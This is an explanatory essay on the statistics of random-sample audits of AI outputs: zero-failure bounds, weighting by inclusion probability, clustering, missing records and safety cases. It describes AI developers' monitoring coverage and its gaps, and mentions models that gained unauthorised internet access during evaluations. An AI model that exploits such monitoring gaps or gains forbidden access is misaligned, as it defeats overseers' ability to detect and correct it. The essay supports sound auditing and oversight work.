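# Random-sample audits of AI outputs when tasks vary and usage shifts

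## What a random sample of AI outputs can show

In a random-sample audit of an AI system, reviewers examine a small, randomly chosen share of the system's outputs to estimate how often all its outputs are defective. The method is much older than AI. Customs officers assay a few samples from a shipload of ore to work out the duty on all of it, and factories accept or reject a batch of parts after inspecting some of them.

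AI developers sample outputs because their systems produce far more than people can read. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document of that name, lists how much of its internal traffic Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sends to automated monitors. It sends all of one category of agent traffic, 25% of impactful tool calls by coding agents, 5% and 0.2% of two other categories that involve tools, and 0.02% of the rest. An automated filter then selects about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's successive steps) a week for a person to read.

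Suppose an AI service produces 10 million outputs in a day and logs all of them. An auditor draws 3,000 at random, and reviewers check each one against a written definition of a defect and find no defects. At two minutes per output, this review takes 100 hours. Reviewing all 10 million at the same rate would take more than 40,000 people a working day.

The log is the *sampling frame*, the list from which the auditor draws, so an output missing from it cannot enter the sample. The *unit* is one output. The auditor could instead have chosen a whole conversation or one run of an agent, and "one in a thousand" would mean something different for each. The *failure rate* is the share of units in a stated population that have the defect; here, the population is that day's 10 million outputs. Each output's *inclusion probability*, its known chance of entering the sample, was 3,000 in 10 million,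 or 0.03%. This is a *simple random sample* because every set of 3,000 outputs was equally likely to be drawn. The calculations below also assume that reviewers recognise a defect when they see one.

### The zero-failure bound

A clean sample does not mean a failure rate of zero. Let the true rate be *p*. One randomly drawn output is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The auditor looks for the rate at which a clean sample would be a one-in-twenty event:

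$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. That value is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. For 3,000 clean outputs it is 0.1%, and 0.1% of 10 million is 10,000 failures a day. (The auditor never draws the same output twice, so the exact formula differs slightly, but with 3,000 out of 10 million the difference is negligible.)

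Doctors know this as the rule of three, which the statistician James Hanley set out in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to apply it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. They recommend it for samples above 30. The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, is useless when there are no failures, because the estimate and its standard error are both zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) reviews the medical and engineering literature on this problem.

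The 95% describes how the procedure behaves over many audits. The table gives the chance of a clean audit at several true rates.

| True failure rate | Failures per day | Chance that all 3,000 sampled outputs are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | below one in a trillion |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 22% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 97% |

So the audit is very good for ruling out a failure rate of one in a hundred, but it is little help in distinguishing 1,000 failures a day from 100.

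If the sample contains failures, auditors can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which applies the same reasoning to any count. One bad output in 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the interval to harmful text from language models and points out that the lower limit is useless when harm is rare, because the sample usually contains no harmful text and the limit is then zero. An auditor with a clean sample of 3,000 can say that the rate is below 0.1% but has no evidence of how far below.

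To put a probability on this particular system's failure rate, the auditor needs a prior, a starting belief about the rate that the sample then updates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for putting real information into the prior, partly because priors that are supposed to contain none give conflicting results. After 3,000 clean outputs, a uniform prior gives a 95% limit of 0.1%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, gives about 0.064%.

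Combining several bounds is also a problem because their pessimism compounds, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose ten products have equal volume and 300 clean reviews each, which gives each product a bound of 1%. Averaging the ten bounds gives 1% for the whole service, although the 3,000 clean reviews together support a bound of 0.1%.

Researchers already use the bound on language models. *REIN* (2026), a paper on teaching models when to abstain, uses it in reverse to bound the chance of a correct answer after *K* independent attempts have all been wrong. At confidence 1 − α, that chance is at most 1 − α^(1/*K*), so after sixteen wrong attempts it could still be as high as 13.4% at 90% confidence. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested a system that translates written requirements into an engineering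 modelling language and revises the result until it passes a conformance check. All 604 test cases ended without errors, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. The paper adds an important restriction, that this figure applies only to cases drawn from the mixture it tested.

The bound is also useful for checking reports that found no problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic reviewed traffic that had run without its usual filters. A Claude model screened every human turn and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Staff read all 62 that came neither from Anthropic's own teams nor from deliberate attempts to provoke the model (red-teaming), plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result for the 62 requires no bound because staff read the whole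 group. The result for the 30, taken alone, is compatible with a misuse rate of up to 9.5% among the transcripts from which they were drawn. Neither result covers transcripts that the screening model failed to flag.

### Why varied outputs do not bias the sample

A random sample of the outputs already in a log is unbiased for claims about those outputs, however varied they are. The log may hold poems, tax advice and shell commands, the mix may change between morning and evening, and one user may receive fifty near-identical answers in a row.

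Simple random sampling does not assume that the items in a population are independent and identically distributed, although textbooks and papers often state that it does. Brus, in *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, traces this mistake to confusion about where the randomness comes from. In classical sampling theory, the population is fixed, and only the auditor's selection is random.

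Brus, who studies the sampling of soils and landscapes, simulated a field in which neighbouring points have similar values. He picked two points at random 1,000 times and found no correlation between the first and second values. When he instead fixed two points 10 metres apart and simulated 1,000 different fields around them, the values were correlated. Likewise, two outputs from one user may be very similar, but when an auditor picks log entries at random, the content of the first pick does not affect which entry is picked second.

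The variance of the sample average is (1 − *n*/*N*)*S*²/*n*, where *n* is the number of units sampled, *N* is the number in the population, and *S*² is the population variance of the quantity under study. For a defect that is either present or absent, *S*² is practically *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of outputs with the defect. Because *S*² depends only on that share, samples of the same size from a log of 10 million sonnets and a log of 10 million outputs from mixed tasks give equally precise estimates if the same share is defective. The method requires a random draw in which every unit has some chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance.

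### Counting failures in a stream

A live service has no finished list of outputs from which to draw 3,000. The auditor can instead select each output for review as it arrives, independently and with probability *q*. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) mentions this procedure for sampling frames of indefinite size. The auditor can then estimate the total number of failures under weak assumptions.

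Write *y*ᵢ = 1 if output *i* is a failure and 0 if it is not, so that the total number of failures *F* is the sum of the *y*ᵢ. Write δᵢ = 1 if the coin selects output *i* and 0 otherwise. The auditor counts the failures in the sample and divides by *q*:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{q}\sum_i \delta_i\, y_i$$

Each δᵢ has mean *q*, so the expected value of the estimate is the sum of *q*·*y*ᵢ/*q*, which is *F*. The estimate is unbiased. The tosses are independent and each has variance *q*(1 − *q*), so the variance of the estimate is

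$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat F) = \frac{1}{q^2}\sum_i y_i^2\, q(1-q) = \frac{F(1-q)}{q}$$

The derivation treats the *y*ᵢ as fixed numbers and assumes nothing about their pattern. The estimate of a period's total is therefore unbiased even if failures double overnight, occur in bursts or all come from one customer, provided that the coin flip that selects an output doesn't depend on its content.

An unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated draws, but any single estimate can be far off when the sample holds few failures. In the running example, *q* is 0.0003. If the day contained 10,000 failures, the auditor would expect to find three, and the standard deviation of the estimate would be about 5,800. The estimate could only move in steps of 3,333. With a million failures, the standard deviation would be about 58,000, or 6% of the total, which is good enough for most purposes. The zero-failure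 bound also has a version for streams. Setting (1 − *q*)^*F* = 0.05 gives *F* ≈ 3/*q*, which is again 10,000 and can be calculated without knowing the total volume.

Units in a random sample may have different chances of selection. The general estimator for such samples is named after Horvitz and Thompson, who wrote *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952). It weights each sampled value by 1/π, where π is that unit's inclusion probability, as shown in the course notes *Unequal probability sampling*. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* illustrates with a small population that the estimator is unbiased.

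The weights make a large difference at rates like Anthropic's. If the monitors caught every failure in the outputs they checked, each failure found in the 25% category would count as four, and each one in the 0.2% category as 500. Finding two failures in the first category and one in the second would give an estimate of 508, with 500 of those coming from the one failure in the second. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes coverage of the 0.02% category as inconsistent. If nobody records the rate that actually applied, the auditor can't calculate the weight.

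### Past outputs and future ones

Every estimate so far has concerned outputs that already exist. The statistician Deming called this kind of study *enumerative*. It estimates how many units in a frame belong to some class, in order to guide action on those same units. A census and an assay of a shipload of ore are both enumerative. An *analytic* study guides a decision about the process that produced the units, and therefore about units that do not exist yet, as when a farmer uses this year's harvest to choose which wheat to plant next year.

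Deming's test for telling them apart is to imagine a 100% sample. A complete count of last week's product would settle an enumerative question, within the limits of the inspection method, but would leave an analytic question open. IT Brief UK reports something close to such a count. Over five months, OpenAI ran an automated monitor on tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. If the monitor covered every trajectory in the period, this result has no sampling error. However, the monitor may have missed cases, and the result describes only a past period, which limits its use for deciding what to deploy next.

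Deming was optimistic about enumerative problems because a larger sample can reduce the sampling error to any desired level. For analytic problems, he held that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision, because nobody can collect enough data on future conditions. He quotes an airline's assurance that nine aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, and asks how past tests could cover all future conditions. His remedy was to have the subject-matter expert specify the range of stress for the tests in advance, and to claim nothing outside that range.

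This is less sceptical in practice than it sounds. Deming also describes a railway where two years of tests showed little relation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of ore in each car. The engineers used this result for planning because their knowledge of the railway made them confident that the next years would be like the last. Statistical theory could not have given them that confidence. *Statistics and Reality* (1998) distinguishes problems that mathematical reasoning alone can solve from the far larger number that also need other knowledge.

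The zero-failure bound is easy to misread because it can answer either kind of question. In the 3,000-output audit, *p* is a share of a finite log, and the formula holds because the auditor drew the outputs at random. In *REIN*, *p* is the chance that one model answers one prompt correctly, and the formula holds because the experimenters keep the prompt and model fixed and sample each completion independently. Neither reason applies when an auditor uses the 0.1% bound for next month's outputs. The auditor must then assume that next month's users and model will behave like those in the log, and the sample contains no evidence for that.

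Brus argues that treating a sample as weaker evidence because its units are alike is wrong when estimating the population's average, but similarly concedes that it is correct when estimating the average of the process that generated the population.

### The audit sample in a safety case

Audits of AI systems usually inform decisions about future use, and a safety case is one common form of argument for such decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use under stated conditions. Its four parts are the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case applies. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

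An audit sample belongs in the evidence part of a safety case. "At most 0.1% of the outputs logged on that day were defective, at 95% confidence" is a sound enumerative statement, but the safety case needs the analytic conclusion that the system will be safe enough when people use it. Drawing that conclusion from the sample requires an argument that future use falls within the safety case's scope. Support for that argument has to come from outside the sample, for instance from controls on who may use the system or from a rule about what happens when the model changes. Buhl and colleagues' illustration includes a rule of the latter kind, which allows a stated amount of improvement in the model's capabilities and requires a new safety case once the model exceeds it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise stresses that in established safety engineering, engineers maintain the safety case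 until the system is decommissioned.

The failure rate that a sample can rule out may also be far above the rate that a safety objective allows. In the same illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat risk as unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 10⁻⁷ or more per year. If we assume, artificially, that every output has the same small, independent chance of setting off such an event, a service with 10 million outputs a day would have to keep that chance below about 3 in 10¹⁷. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 10¹⁷ reviewed outputs with no failures. A catastrophic-risk objective therefore needs a different kind of argument from sampling, which can support claims about common, modest defects.

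These limits now matter in practice. In September 2026, six AI companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said in the article that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings tested. He was speaking of evaluations in general. A random sample of real traffic does better than most because it captures actual use, but only use up to the day the sample is drawn.

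### Four ways the inference fails

Even when nobody is trying to defeat the audit, the step from sample to claim can go wrong in four ways.

A random sample may contain too few rare cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records to find four evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. If each incident had left a single transcript, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including any of them.

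The sampling frame may be incomplete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended its offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agentic use of its frontier models. Any use that remains unmonitored has an inclusion probability of zero, so weighting the sample cannot correct for its omission.

Sampled outputs may depend on one another, as when an auditor draws 30 users and reads 100 outputs from each. The auditor can't treat these as 3,000 separate draws, because the formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ assumes independence. If failures cluster in a few users, 3,000 clean outputs may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones.

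The system or its use may also change after the sampling. A new model version may go live, or new customers may bring tasks that were rare in the old log. The 0.1% bound remains valid for the day of the sampling, but the outputs that now matter come from a different mix.

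## Sampling theory: how rare tasks, clustered defects and missing records weaken an audit

### A rare task that fails often

Suppose that 0.1% of the same service's 10 million daily outputs are conversions of old payroll files, and that the system gets 20% of these conversions wrong and everything else right. It then produces 2,000 failures a day among 10,000 conversions, and the failure rate for the whole log is 0.02%.

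When an auditor draws 3,000 outputs at random, the chance that none of them is a failure is

$$(1-0.0002)^{3000} \approx e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$$

So the audit will more likely than not find nothing wrong with a service that ruins one payroll file in five.

When this happens, the sample usually does contain payroll files. Samples contain three on average, and only about 5% contain none. In about half of all audits, reviewers read at least one conversion, find every conversion they read correct, and pass the service. Three conversions are too few to reveal a 20% failure rate, since all three will be correct about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). On their own, three correct conversions are compatible with any failure rate up to 63% for that task.

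The auditor's overall claim is still true, because the real failure rate is 0.02% and the zero-failure bound after a clean sample is 0.1%. But the system could fail on every payroll file without exceeding 0.1% overall, so the bound is no use to a customer who sends only payroll files. The auditor would need about 15,000 random outputs, or 500 hours of reading, to have a 95% chance of catching even one failure. Drawing 14 outputs from the payroll conversions alone would give the same chance.

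Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures a clean result's strength as evidence by dividing its probability if the system has the problem by its probability if the system does not. Here that ratio is 0.55 to 1. An auditor who began with even odds that payroll conversion was broken should still put the chance at 35% after a clean audit. If the sample size stays the same, the ratio approaches 1 as failures become rarer, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence at all. A clean result can be strong evidence when failures are common. Kaur calculates that 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate by about 14, but the odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by only 1.3.

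### Many rare tasks at once

An auditor who knew about the payroll files could check them directly. This is harder when the mix of tasks is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few types are common and many rare types together make up much of the traffic.

Suppose 20 common task types make up half the log, and 5,000 rare types, each with 1,000 outputs a day, make up the other half. A random sample of 3,000 outputs has about 1,500 from the rare types, an average of 0.3 per type. About 3,700 of the 5,000 rare types don't appear in the sample, and they account for 37% of the day's traffic.

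The auditor can estimate that share without knowing how many types exist. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Statisticians call the share of a population that belongs to types absent from the sample the *missing mass*. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

$$\hat M = \frac{K_1}{n}$$

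where *K*₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once in the sample and *n* is the sample size. If ten sampled outputs consist of four emails, three summaries, a translation, a poem and a tax question, three types occur once. The estimate is that 30% of the log belongs to types the auditor has not yet seen.

This works because each output can be treated as a new draw and compared with the other *n* − 1. Its type is new to them only if it occurs once in the whole sample, so the share of outputs whose type occurs once estimates how often one more draw would bring a new type. In the example with 5,000 rare types, about 1,111 types should occur exactly once, or 37% of the 3,000 outputs, which matches the true share.

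The estimate is fairly accurate for any mix of tasks, as long as the draws are independent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case expected squared error is between 0.608/*n* and 0.618/*n*. For 3,000 outputs, that means a typical error of at most 1.4 percentage points, which is small compared with 37% but large if the true share is 0.1%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the missing mass has a reliably small relative error for every possible distribution, and that it may be a bad idea to assume the missing mass is zero.

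The Good–Turing estimate measures how much of the traffic belongs to unseen task types, not how well the system handles them. A type counts as seen after one appearance, so the payroll files would usually count as covered. The estimate also depends on how finely the auditor divides tasks. If "poem" is split into "sonnet", "haiku" and "limerick", more types occur only once and the estimate rises. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* points out that most results about the missing mass concern the total for all unseen types. Those results don't show how common any particular unseen type is.

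A random sample still bounds the failures in unseen types collectively. If all 1,500 outputs sampled from the rare half of the log are clean, the failure rate across that half is below 0.2%. This bound includes the 3,700 types that never came up, because their outputs had the same chance of selection as any others. But 0.2% of 5 million outputs is 10,000 failures a day, enough for ten of the rare types to fail every time without the auditor knowing which ones they are.

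### Outputs that fail together

So far the auditor has drawn outputs one at a time. Reviewers often need the whole session to judge one output, so an auditor might instead draw 150 sessions and read 20 outputs in each. This also gives 3,000 outputs, but they are not independent if failures cluster in a few sessions.

Let *r* be the correlation between failures in the same session. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the outputs in a session always pass or fail together. Each of the *m* outputs in a session has variance *S*², and each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of *rS*². The variance of the session's average is therefore

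$$\frac{mS^2 + m(m-1)\,rS^2}{m^2} = \frac{S^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Kish. With 20 outputs per session and *r* = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so 3,000 outputs carry about as much information as 450 independent ones.

Kaur warns that putting 450 into the zero-failure formula is only a rough approximation, because the design effect describes variance. A better method is the beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from session to session. The last two columns below use this model.

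| Correlation *r* | Equivalent independent outputs | Chance of a clean audit if 0.1% of outputs fail | 95% upper limit after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 5% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,030 | 20% | 0.18% |
| 0.3 | 450 | 42% | 0.35% |
| 1 | 150 | 86% | 2.0% |

At *r* = 0.3 the rough method gives a limit of 0.67%, about twice the beta-binomial one, so here it is too cautious. Under both methods, clustering makes a clean audit more likely at the same failure rate, so an auditor who ignores clustering will pass too many systems.

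The clustering matters here only because the auditor sampled whole sessions rather than single outputs, a point for which *GYROval* cites Abadie and colleagues. Sampling whole sessions may still be better if it saves enough reviewing time, but then the auditor has to count sessions as well as outputs.

Real values of *r* can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three language-model tests, with and without allowing for related questions. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that treated every question as independent. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 for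 RACE-H, another reading test. The MGSM figure implies an *r* of about 0.28, close to the value in the example above. However, these are correlations between right answers on test questions, and defects in deployed systems may cluster more or less.

An auditor can't estimate *r* from a sample with no failures, because there is nothing to correlate. The estimate has to come from an earlier audit that did find failures, or from a deliberately pessimistic guess. Even when the sample contains failures, the usual corrections for clustering are unreliable with few groups. According to *GYROval*, they need about 50 groups, and with 11 to 20 groups a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. If a company treats customers as the groups and most of its traffic comes from 15 large ones, it has this problem however many outputs it reviews.

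### What counts as one failure

The choice of unit also changes what the failure rate means. Suppose reviewers read 150 agent sessions, each with 20 actions of 500 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write). They find three bad actions, all in one session, and the harmful part of each is a 20-token command.

| Unit | Failures | Units reviewed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 1 | 150 | 0.67% |
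| Action | 3 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Token | 60 | 1,500,000 | 0.004% |

All three figures are correct. The per-token rate is the least useful for most decisions, partly because a wordier model would lower it without making fewer mistakes. The per-session rate best suits someone deciding whether to let an agent run unattended for an afternoon. If a single action can delete a database, an engineer needs the per-action rate to decide which actions require approval.

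Converting between per-action and per-session failure rates requires knowing how failures cluster. If 0.1% of actions fail and every session has 20 actions, the share of sessions with a failure could be as low as 0.1%, if every action in those sessions fails, or as high as 2%, if no session has more than one failure.

Kaur found this problem in Anthropic's published account of Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response that was more harmful than a fixed refusal, a rate of 1.2% per prompt (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users, could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

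In red-teaming, the unit can be larger still. When an expert sends a model a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the previous one, Kaur counts them all as one trial because they are not independent. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed.

### Records missing from the log

More data would help with each problem so far, even if getting it takes a lot of work. But a larger sample from the same incomplete log would still leave out the missing records.

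Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error this causes. Let *G* be 1 for an output that fails and 0 for one that doesn't, and let *R* be 1 if the log contains the output and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *G* over the log differs from its average over all outputs by the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by the average of *R*. Rewriting the covariance as a correlation gives

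$$\bar G_{\text{log}} - \bar G_{\text{all}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here *f* is the share of outputs in the log, σ is the standard deviation of *G* over all outputs, and ρ is the correlation between being in the log and failing. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the log came about, as long as the recorded values are correct.

Meng then asked how large a simple random sample would have to be to give the same average squared error. The answer is approximately

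$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

With 1% of the population recorded and a correlation of 0.005, the log is worth about 404 random outputs. The population size does not appear in the formula, so this holds for a log of 100,000 outputs out of 10 million and for one of 10 million out of a billion.

Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting it to a large online survey. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible American voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. As the data grow, the textbook confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on the 2024 election, shows how fast the error grows when measured in standard errors. If the correlation and the share of the population recorded stay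 fixed, it grows with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the data doubles it.

Random selection avoids this because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically around one over the square root of the population size, or about 0.0003 for 10 million outputs. An unplanned recording process is unlikely to produce a ρ that close to zero by chance.

The "effective sample size" here differs from the one in the table on clustering, despite sharing its name. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, Kish's version measures extra variance but ignores selection bias, which Meng's includes. Drawing more sessions therefore improves Kish's figure, while reading more of a biased log barely affects Meng's.

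Meng's figure of 400 suits votes, which split near the middle, but can mislead an auditor looking for rare failures. When failures are rare, the correlation between failing and being recorded cannot be very negative. With a failure rate of 0.02% and 1% of outputs recorded, Meng's limits put its lowest possible value at about −0.0014, and at that value the log contains no failures. This would happen in the payroll example if the conversion tool never wrote to the log. An auditor could then read all 100,000 recorded outputs and find none of the day's 2,000 failures. The formula would still give an effective sample of about 5,000, although 5,000 outputs drawn at random from the whole service would have a 63% chance of including at least one failure.

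The correlation can also be positive. If complaints trigger recording, failures might enter the log 4.5 times as often as other outputs. The correlation would then be about 0.005, and the log would show a failure rate of 0.09% when the true rate is 0.02%.

Even a small gap in the log can greatly weaken an audit. Suppose the log contains 99% of outputs and a random sample of 3,000 from it contains no failures. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.1% for logged outputs, but every output in the missing 1% could be a failure. Without further assumptions, the limit for the whole service is therefore about 1.1%, eleven times higher. The auditor can calculate this limit only by knowing the size of the gap, for instance from billing records that count every request.

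In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested how biased selection affects estimates from conversations with language models. They used PRISM, a dataset in which users rated every response for satisfaction, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed these samples as if they were random. With 5% of responses sampled, the correlation between selection and rating had a magnitude of only 0.029. By Meng's formula, such a sample is about as accurate as a random sample of 63 responses. The bias remained as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true values far less than 95% of the time.

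An AI grader doesn't solve this. In prediction-powered inference, a model predicts the grade of every output, and the analyst corrects the average prediction using the outputs that people have graded. If those outputs are a biased selection, the correction has the same bias. Kawano and colleagues note that in deployed systems, conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint or a flag, and that analysts cannot confirm any model of that selection from the graded conversations alone. They recommend random sampling with known probabilities from the start.

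*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to criticism of a large COVID-19 survey, makes a reasonable case against judging data by Meng's formula alone. It accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination rates, but argues that the survey's purpose was to detect trends quickly and locally, and that the correlation in the formula is a poor guide to whether it can do so. It also points out that the formula leaves out errors other than sampling bias. Both points apply to AI logs. A log that always omits the same tenth of traffic may misestimate the failure rate but still show a sudden rise in failures, as long as the rise also affects the recorded traffic. And reviewers can miss defects even in a complete log.

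### Does the argument rule out withheld test sets?

Developers often estimate a model's accuracy with a withheld test set, which contains examples they keep out of training. Writing about image recognition, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) use Meng's formula in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* to argue that this practice has little statistical foundation. Dataset builders typically choose categories and fill each one with images from search engines or their own cameras. This resembles quota sampling, an old polling method that does not select at random within each quota.

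They first put the largest possible correlation into Meng's formula, because nobody knows the actual correlation between an image's being in the test set and the model's getting it right. The resulting limit on the error is too wide to be useful and does not shrink as the test set grows. They then assume a correlation of about 0.1 and a test set that contains half of all possible images, which gives an error of up to 5 percentage points. They conclude that an estimate within 5 points requires at least half the population, which would be 5 × 10¹⁹ images if there were 10²⁰ possible images.

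The first step is sound. Accuracy on a test set assembled for convenience doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere, and adding more images of the same kind doesn't change that.

The second doesn't follow, because the correlation can't stay at 0.1 as the test set shrinks. Goldman and Tsotsos quote a limit under which a correlation of 0.1 is possible only if the test set contains at least about 1% of all images. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, the correlation cannot exceed about three in a million. With a correlation that small, the error could still be 50 points or only half a point, so the formula can't support their further suggestion that performance estimates are likely to be far from the truth, which needs empirical evidence.

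*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two well-known image collections by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, which the researchers attributed to slightly harder images. Goldman and Tsotsos cite these drops to support their case, and drops of this size are serious for anyone who needs to know the failure rate. But the models ranked in almost exactly the same order on the new test sets, so the old ones were still good for choosing the better of two models. Neither the old nor the new test sets were random samples of real use, so the comparison doesn't show how much either differs from real use.

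Language-model tests have similar weaknesses. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 27.0% relied on convenience sampling, such as reusing exam questions, and only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. So the tests do not represent ordinary traffic, though they may well resemble real attacks. The comparison does not measure how much the failure rates differ.

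Goldman and Tsotsos exempt true random samples from their conclusion. They give the example of a hospital that tests a model on every X-ray from one year. The test results should hold for the next year if the hospital's X-rays do not change much. The exemption also applies to an audit that draws at random from a complete log, and conclusions about the period the log covers do not require the assumption that the data will stay similar.

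### Where the numbers have to come from

The formulas show how much a given amount of rarity, clustering or missing data would weaken an audit, but auditors have to measure those amounts. For a coding assistant, they would need to find out how much of the traffic consists of rare tasks, and whether failures come from a few customers or from all of them.

The correlation in Meng's formula is the hardest term to obtain. A log contains only recorded outputs, so it gives no direct information about how they differ from unrecorded ones. Meng could calculate the correlation for the 2016 election because the vote later revealed the true result, and suggests using values from past elections as a starting point for future ones. AI services have no equivalent event that reveals the true result, but an operator could create a substitute by recording everything for a short period, reviewing a random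 sample of it, and comparing the result with what the usual log would have shown.

Published reports rarely include the data an outsider would need to estimate any of this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier AI developers, Kaur found only one measured harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

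## Records from deployed AI systems: long tails, changing use and defects that checks missed

AI companies publish some of the figures used in these formulas. Anthropic and OpenAI sample their own traffic and report what people use the models for, how long an agent works at a stretch, and how often certain sensitive subjects come up. They have also described defects that their checks missed. The usage figures are detailed enough to work out what a random sample of 3,000 would have contained, although none of these records is an audit of the kind described above.

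### Long turns in a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in each turn. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable too. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

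A random sample of 3,000 turns from January would have contained about three longer than 45 minutes. If the auditor found no failures in those three, the failure rate among such turns could still be as high as 63%, as with the three payroll files. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 long turns, so the auditor would have to draw about 300,000 turns at random.

A sample of 3,000 is also too small to track the change. In 99% of such samples, zero to seven turns exceed the true 99.9th percentile. The auditor can therefore conclude little more than that this percentile is above the eighth-longest turn in the sample, and it may be above the longest.

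Counting turns understates the importance of long ones. A 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median turns. If the agent made mistakes at a constant rate per minute, the long turn would contain, on average, 60 times as many mistakes as a median turn, but an audit of turns would still count it once.

People may also supervise complex work less closely. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true shares may be lower. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more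 often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to supervise differently rather than simply less.

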